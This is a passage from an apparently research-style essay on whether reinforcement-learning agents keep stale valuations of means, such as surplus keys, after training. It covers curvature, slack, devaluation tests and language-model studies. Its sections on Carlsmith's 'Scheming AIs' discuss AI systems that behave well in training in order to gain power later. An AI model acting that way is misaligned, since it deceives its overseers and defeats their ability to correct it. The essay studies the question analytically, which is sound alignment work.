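The study has two important limits as evidence about stale valuations. The first goal earned reward directly, so it was never only a means to something else. Because the second stage never contradicted the old preference, the study also cannot show how quickly contradictions would have removed it. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, although the many combinations of goals partly make up for this.

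In *Reward Inflation* (2026), by contrast, training had plenty to correct, because the new reward constantly opposed the old habit. Its agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. After a million training steps, they were rewarded for running backwards instead of forwards. Agents recovered both with and without the paper's proposed training method, and the method's advantage was mainly in the first 200,000 steps after the change. The scores do not show whether any attraction to running forwards remained.

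### Traces in language models

Language models also retain traces of earlier training after their behaviour has changed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small models to predict sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them only on sequences that the grammar could produce without some of its rules. The old behaviour soon disappeared, but the internal information behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

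*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reversed an earlier round of fine-tuning until the models' behaviour scored the same as before that round. The reversed models still assigned the first round's data a higher probability than the original model did. Models that had undergone more of the first round also relearned the behaviour it had trained faster.

A related idea, elasticity, is that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ji and colleagues, in which models trained on more desirable examples performed better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on examples of the opposite behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models. The effects of pretraining outlast those of fine-tuning here, as they would if fine-tuning changed only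 the behaviour its examples covered.

These results make it risky to conclude from behaviour alone that an agent no longer values something. An agent may skip surplus keys because training has lowered the value it places on them, or because something it learned later outweighs an old value that is still there. But the language-model studies measured knowledge of text, not how much a model values a means to an end, and none of them related the speed of forgetting to curvature.

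### A direct test

Psychologists use a related test on animals, called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to perform an action for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by feeding the animal until it is full. If the animal still performs the action, it is acting out of habit. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) notes that habits often become insensitive to such changes after extensive training.

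Keys and Chests could support a similar experiment with a small change to the training schedule:

1. Train agents only in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, until they reliably seek keys.
2. Copy each agent and continue training the copies on different mixes, with mazes of 10 keys and 3 chests making up between 0% and 10%.
3. At regular intervals, test a frozen copy that already holds enough keys at a fork with a surplus key one way and a chest the other, and record the odds that it goes for the key.
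4. Train fresh agents on the second mix alone and give them the same test.

The fresh agents are an essential control because, if they hoard as many keys as the retrained ones, the hoarding comes from the second mix and not from a habit left over from earlier training.

To test the role of curvature, the researchers would measure it before the second phase, along the direction in the weights that most affects the choice at the fork. They would use this measurement to predict a half-life, then compare the prediction with the observed half-life. The second phase should use plain gradient descent at first, because Adam changes how the half-life depends on curvature. With plain gradient descent, if rarity is the only source of flatness, making surplus keys ten times rarer should make the half-life ten times longer. Reducing the penalty for the detour instead should also make the half-life ten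 times longer, provided it lowers the measured curvature by a factor of ten.

The shape of the decline would help distinguish low curvature, under which the habit fades ever more slowly, from saturation, under which it ends fairly suddenly. The test should also record the critic's prediction for a surplus key, because that prediction may change at a different time from the policy.

One run of ordinary training in Keys and Chests took about an hour on a single graphics processor. Training eight agents on each of six mixes, with fresh agents for comparison, would take about a hundred hours, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments took 1,200. The result would count against the argument if the old habit disappeared equally fast in steep and flat directions, or if it lasted just as long when surplus keys were common.

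## Whether a valuation that persists has become a terminal goal

According to step 6 of the argument, a valuation that survives training may come to function as a terminal value. Suppose the key collector has trained for a long time in mazes with too many keys and still goes out of its way to fetch them. It may be acting on a false belief that every key will open a chest, or it may just have a habit of walking to any key it sees. Step 6 is right about this case only if the agent seeks keys for their own sake and uses what it knows about the maze to get them.

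New facts can correct a false belief. A reply to Richard Ngo's forum post *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal …* notes that someone who eats spinach only for their health might stop if they learn it isn't healthy, while liking chocolate doesn't depend on such a belief.

### Testing the key collector

The table compares two versions of the agent on three tests. One version plans at every step how to get from keys to chests, and the other acts on a stored value for keys. The weights stay fixed during the tests, so the agent can react to what it sees but training cannot change it.

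| Test | Plans from keys to chests | Acts on a stored worth |
|---|---|---|
| Show it that every chest is already open | stops fetching keys | keeps fetching them |
| Then make keys harder to reach | makes no detour at all | makes any detour that loses less than the stored worth |
| Put keys where only a new plan can reach them | makes no such plan | makes one only if the stored worth feeds into its planning |

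Besides outcome devaluation, psychologists use contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes as leaving the reward attractive but providing it whether or not the animal acts. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, researchers have found it useful to call an action goal-directed only if it responds to both kinds of change. In the mazes, the experimenter could either remove the reward for opening chests or leave the chests open so that the agent doesn't need keys. Open chests are the better test of a stale valuation, because when the key collector's mazes changed, chests were worth as much as before but extra keys no longer helped to open them.

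The choice of test matters because an agent might store which situations usually follow getting a key, but check the current value of those situations each time it decides. Such an agent would stop collecting keys as soon as chests no longer contained rewards, but would keep collecting them if the chests were already open. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that the early animal studies changed only the reward, so they could not distinguish this kind of agent from a full planner.

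An agent that keeps fetching keys may also have failed to notice that the chests are open. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation makes goal-directed actions look like habits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that misperception can account for a large share of an agent's mistakes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on a text grid, and trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This figure is rough because the reconstructions got only about 70% of the squares right.

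The test of how much reward an agent will give up for a key should come after the open chests. Before then, an agent that wrongly believes a key will earn it 0.3 will give up as much as an agent that values the key at 0.3 for its own sake. Afterwards, only the second agent will still give up reward for keys. It will give up a chest worth 1 for four surplus keys, which it values at 1.2 in total, but not for one.

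Some animals give up a lot of reward to pursue things that merely accompany it. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes pigeons in a long box, where a light came on at one end before food appeared at the other. The pigeons walked over to peck the light, and continued even when the food was available so briefly that they missed it. In another experiment, pecking the light cancelled the food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that only one pigeon collected more than 90% of the available rewards. In the paper's simulation, the less restrained birds lose almost half.

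The light only signalled food, whereas a key helped to open chests. Still, the pigeons' behaviour shows that an attraction can outlast any benefit from acting on it. Results from the devaluation test are mixed. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found what its title states. Sign tracking is approaching the signal, and goal tracking is approaching the place where the food arrives. But *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation* cites other work in which sign tracking did respond to the value of the reward. It also reports that when moving a lever cancels the reward, animals learn to bite and grab the lever less but still turn towards it and sniff it. An agent might similarly stop making long detours for keys but remain attracted to them when the detour is short.

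Arghal and colleagues found something like this when they added a key to the grid. When a locked door made the key necessary, the language model picked it up in every run. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It collected a useless key in 67% of runs on grids where the key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. So the model collected the useless key more often when doing so didn't lengthen its route, although the grids differed in other ways too. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the task in the prompt.

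An agent that fails the open-chest test and accepts a loss to collect useless keys may still only have a habit of walking towards keys it can see. One could test whether it plans to get keys by putting one behind a block that the agent has previously pushed aside only to reach chests. An agent with only the habit would get stuck at the block, whereas one that plans to get keys would push it away. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Its attraction to keys had carried over to a new situation, but it had no workable plan for getting them.

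Brown and Young found better-organized preferences in new situations. Their ratings assume that odds multiply, so an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The ratings worked well even though half of the 24 test objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training. But the agents could reach every object by walking through a maze, as they had in training, so the experiment didn't test whether they would make new plans to get what they preferred.

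### How much less than maximal reward training tolerates

A stale valuation can become a terminal value only if training leaves it in place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Its section *On “slack” in training* (2023) uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximal reward. Training with little slack is like a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind, while training with a lot of slack is like one where people can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make some profit.

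For example, Carlsmith considers a model trained to help people with science. With a lot of slack, it might end up with a general curiosity that sometimes distracts it from helping, which is less likely with little slack because the distraction reduces reward. He admits that he has no great way of making the idea of slack much more precise, and that it may be misleading. He suspects that reinforcement learning currently has more slack than pretraining, and that developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

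Curvature and training time make part of this precise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, more than 90% of an error survives where the curvature is below 0.0001, and less than 5% survives where it is above 0.003. By the earlier bound, an error that began at size 1 can reduce reward by at most about 0.00009 in any one direction after those 10,000 steps. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound, which agrees with Carlsmith's suggestion that longer training reduces slack.

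Slack, as Carlsmith describes it, is about how much reward a model gives up, which doesn't by itself determine how long an error lasts. Two errors that reduce reward equally can have very different half-lives. A saturated policy can lose nearly all the available reward for hundreds of thousands of steps, and a KL penalty can preserve an error however long training lasts.

Carlsmith also wants to compare models with quite different goals, such as one that wants to help and one that is merely curious. Curvature describes the loss near a single minimum and doesn't predict which of several distant minima training will reach, so it captures slack only for small errors in an agent that is already nearly right.

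### Goals that cost nothing in training

Even training with no slack can leave a wrong goal in place. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold things. A model that wants anything gold earns the same reward as one that wants only gold coins. But a model that sometimes goes after red things earns less, so training with no slack would remove that tendency.

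Longer training therefore helps against a goal that slightly reduces reward, but not against one that doesn't reduce it at all. To correct the second kind, developers need new situations. If they add gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins, and reward only coins, wanting everything gold starts to reduce reward. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training" because it uses only situations that developers can create.

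Once such situations exist, slack again affects how long the error lasts. Suppose surplus keys have always lain on the way to a chest, so overvaluing them doesn't increase the loss and the error never shrinks. If one maze in a thousand then requires the agent to choose how much effort to spend on surplus keys, the error has a half-life of about 6,900 steps under the earlier model at a learning rate of 0.1, so most of it would remain after a short run.

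### Why a goal that costs nothing might drift

In discussing an AI that performs well in training only to gain power later, Carlsmith raises an objection he credits to Katja Grace. The AI behaves the same way in training whether it wants power to make paperclips or staples. Nothing then prevents training from replacing one goal with the other, so the content of the goal seems free to "float around". The objection applies to any goal whose content makes no difference to reward.

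Where the loss is exactly flat, the gradient neither corrects a stale valuation nor preserves it. Where the loss curves slightly, the gradient pulls the valuation only towards the correct value. The stale valuation therefore lasts only as long as nothing else changes it, unless a KL penalty pulls the agent back towards a reference model that had the same valuation.

How far the valuation moves depends on the other influences on the weights. In the full report, Carlsmith mentions regularization. Weight decay, a common form of it, can erase a valuation even where the loss is flat, while gradient noise may have little effect there if it shrinks with the curvature. Grace's objection is therefore strongest for long training runs with substantial weight decay and weakest for short runs at a low learning rate.

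Random drift seldom corrects an error, though. If the value of a surplus key starts at 0.3 and drifts with a standard deviation of 0.2, it has only about a 7% chance of ending within 0.05 of the correct value, 0. The objection makes it harder to predict which unintended values an agent will have after training, but it gives little reason to expect the agent to have none. It does count against treating a surviving valuation as a fixed goal that the agent will keep through any amount of further training.

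### Would it do any harm?

A valuation that barely hurts performance in training may also barely hurt it afterwards, which is reasonable to expect if the agent's later situations resemble its training. Most stale valuations might then make the agent waste a few steps occasionally and never matter.

Marklund and colleagues consider a more hopeful version of this objection, which is that treating people's means as ends would merely lead an agent to do tasks the way people do them. Their three-state world is a counterexample. They prove that however slight the confusion of means with ends, it leads to the worst possible result in that world if the final reward is large enough and the wait before the next attempt is long enough. They expect similar trouble in other environments that meet two conditions:

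- Some state gives a high reward, but the agent cannot visit it often.
- Another state is a useful step towards reward but earns well below the average itself, and the agent can visit it often.

They have not proved this for environments in general, and they note that their definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real ones.

Their theorem is about a faulty reward function, but an agent that plans to maximize a faulty stored worth has the same problem. Suppose a chest gives a reward of 1 every 100 steps, and the agent has to wait beside it to collect. Elsewhere it can pick up a useless key at every step. If it values each key at 0.02, collecting keys seems to yield 0.02 per step and waiting for the chest only 0.01, so it never opens the chest. If the chest gave its reward every 10 steps, the same agent would ignore the keys. An error too small to affect any choice in one maze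 can make the agent lose all its reward in another.

### Agents without a separate store of values

The argument treats the value of a key as a number that training can leave alone while changing the rest of the agent, but a network may have no such separate number. Carlsmith questions whether a model has a "goal slot" distinct from the skills that serve its goals. He imagines being an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While he works, a machine adjusts his brain to make successful stacking more likely. If his values were separate from his skills, he would remain the same altruist and only get better at stacking bricks. He thinks it plausible that he would instead learn to love good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at badly stacked bricks.

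The example supports part of step 6, since the altruist comes to value a means for its own sake. But it suggests that a valuation may change as training changes other things. If the value of keys shares weights with skills the agent still needs, improving those skills will also change the value. The machine rewards brick-stacking throughout, so the example doesn't show whether the love of bricks would persist if the task changed.

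Some evidence suggests that language models don't keep such information in one place. Arghal and colleagues tried to change their model's moves by replacing its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This worked only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once. But their experiment was about where things were on the grid, not how much the model valued them.

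The objection makes step 6 harder to test, because looking inside a network may not reveal a separate value for keys, and researchers would then have to rely on what the agent does. It doesn't undermine the mathematics of persistence, since a million weights can jointly determine one valuation. Stable preferences are also still possible. Brown and Young could predict each agent's choices from a few numbers, whether or not the networks stored similar numbers.

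Ngo goes further and argues that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. He compares values to genes. A plant's genes for chlorophyll hardly ever change, and other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes are hard to replace only because they evolved early and many other genes now depend on them, though calling them terminal could still yield correct predictions. In his view, human values develop similarly, as early strategies become hard to replace and give rise to further ones. It is therefore enough to ask which goals have power over which others and how easily each can be replaced.

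If Ngo is right, people's deepest values persist because much else depends on them. Changing one would disrupt behaviour at once, so in a network the loss would curve steeply there. A stale valuation in a flat direction persists for almost the opposite reason, because little in training depends on it. It may last, but it lacks the power over other goals that makes terminal values important, which is a serious reason to doubt step 6. One reply to Ngo also casts doubt on how often strategies become values, since many people never come to love their jobs.

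### Would a capable agent drop a useless goal?

An agent that understands its situation might notice that extra keys are useless and stop collecting them. Another reply to Ngo compares subgoals to employees, whom a company hires to help with its work and fires when they stop helping. Some subgoals are "sticky", just as some employees are hard to fire.

*managed vs unmanaged agency* explains how this might happen. A person who wants caffeine sets out to get coffee, but the machine is broken and they decide on tea. The subgoal of getting coffee should then end, but it may keep pushing them towards the coffee shop if the larger goal has no control over it. The post describes this control as a matter of degree rather than a sharp division between means and ends.

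A key collector that plans from keys to chests includes keys in a plan only if they lead to an unopened chest. If the agent instead stores a value for keys themselves, it may know that a key will open nothing and still assign it a value of 0.3. Greater intelligence would help it see what keys are good for, but would not by itself give it a reason to stop wanting them. It would have a reason if keys got in the way of something it valued more.

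Only experiments can show how often learned behaviour loses its connection to a larger goal. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many devaluation studies, actions remained goal-directed even after extensive training. For language models, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found that ten recent models took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was of no use. This suggests that usefulness affects what such models do, but the shortcuts were not habits that had been rewarded in training and later became useless. In about one run in six, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up a key it could not use, even though it reasoned before moving and its prompt explained keys and doors.
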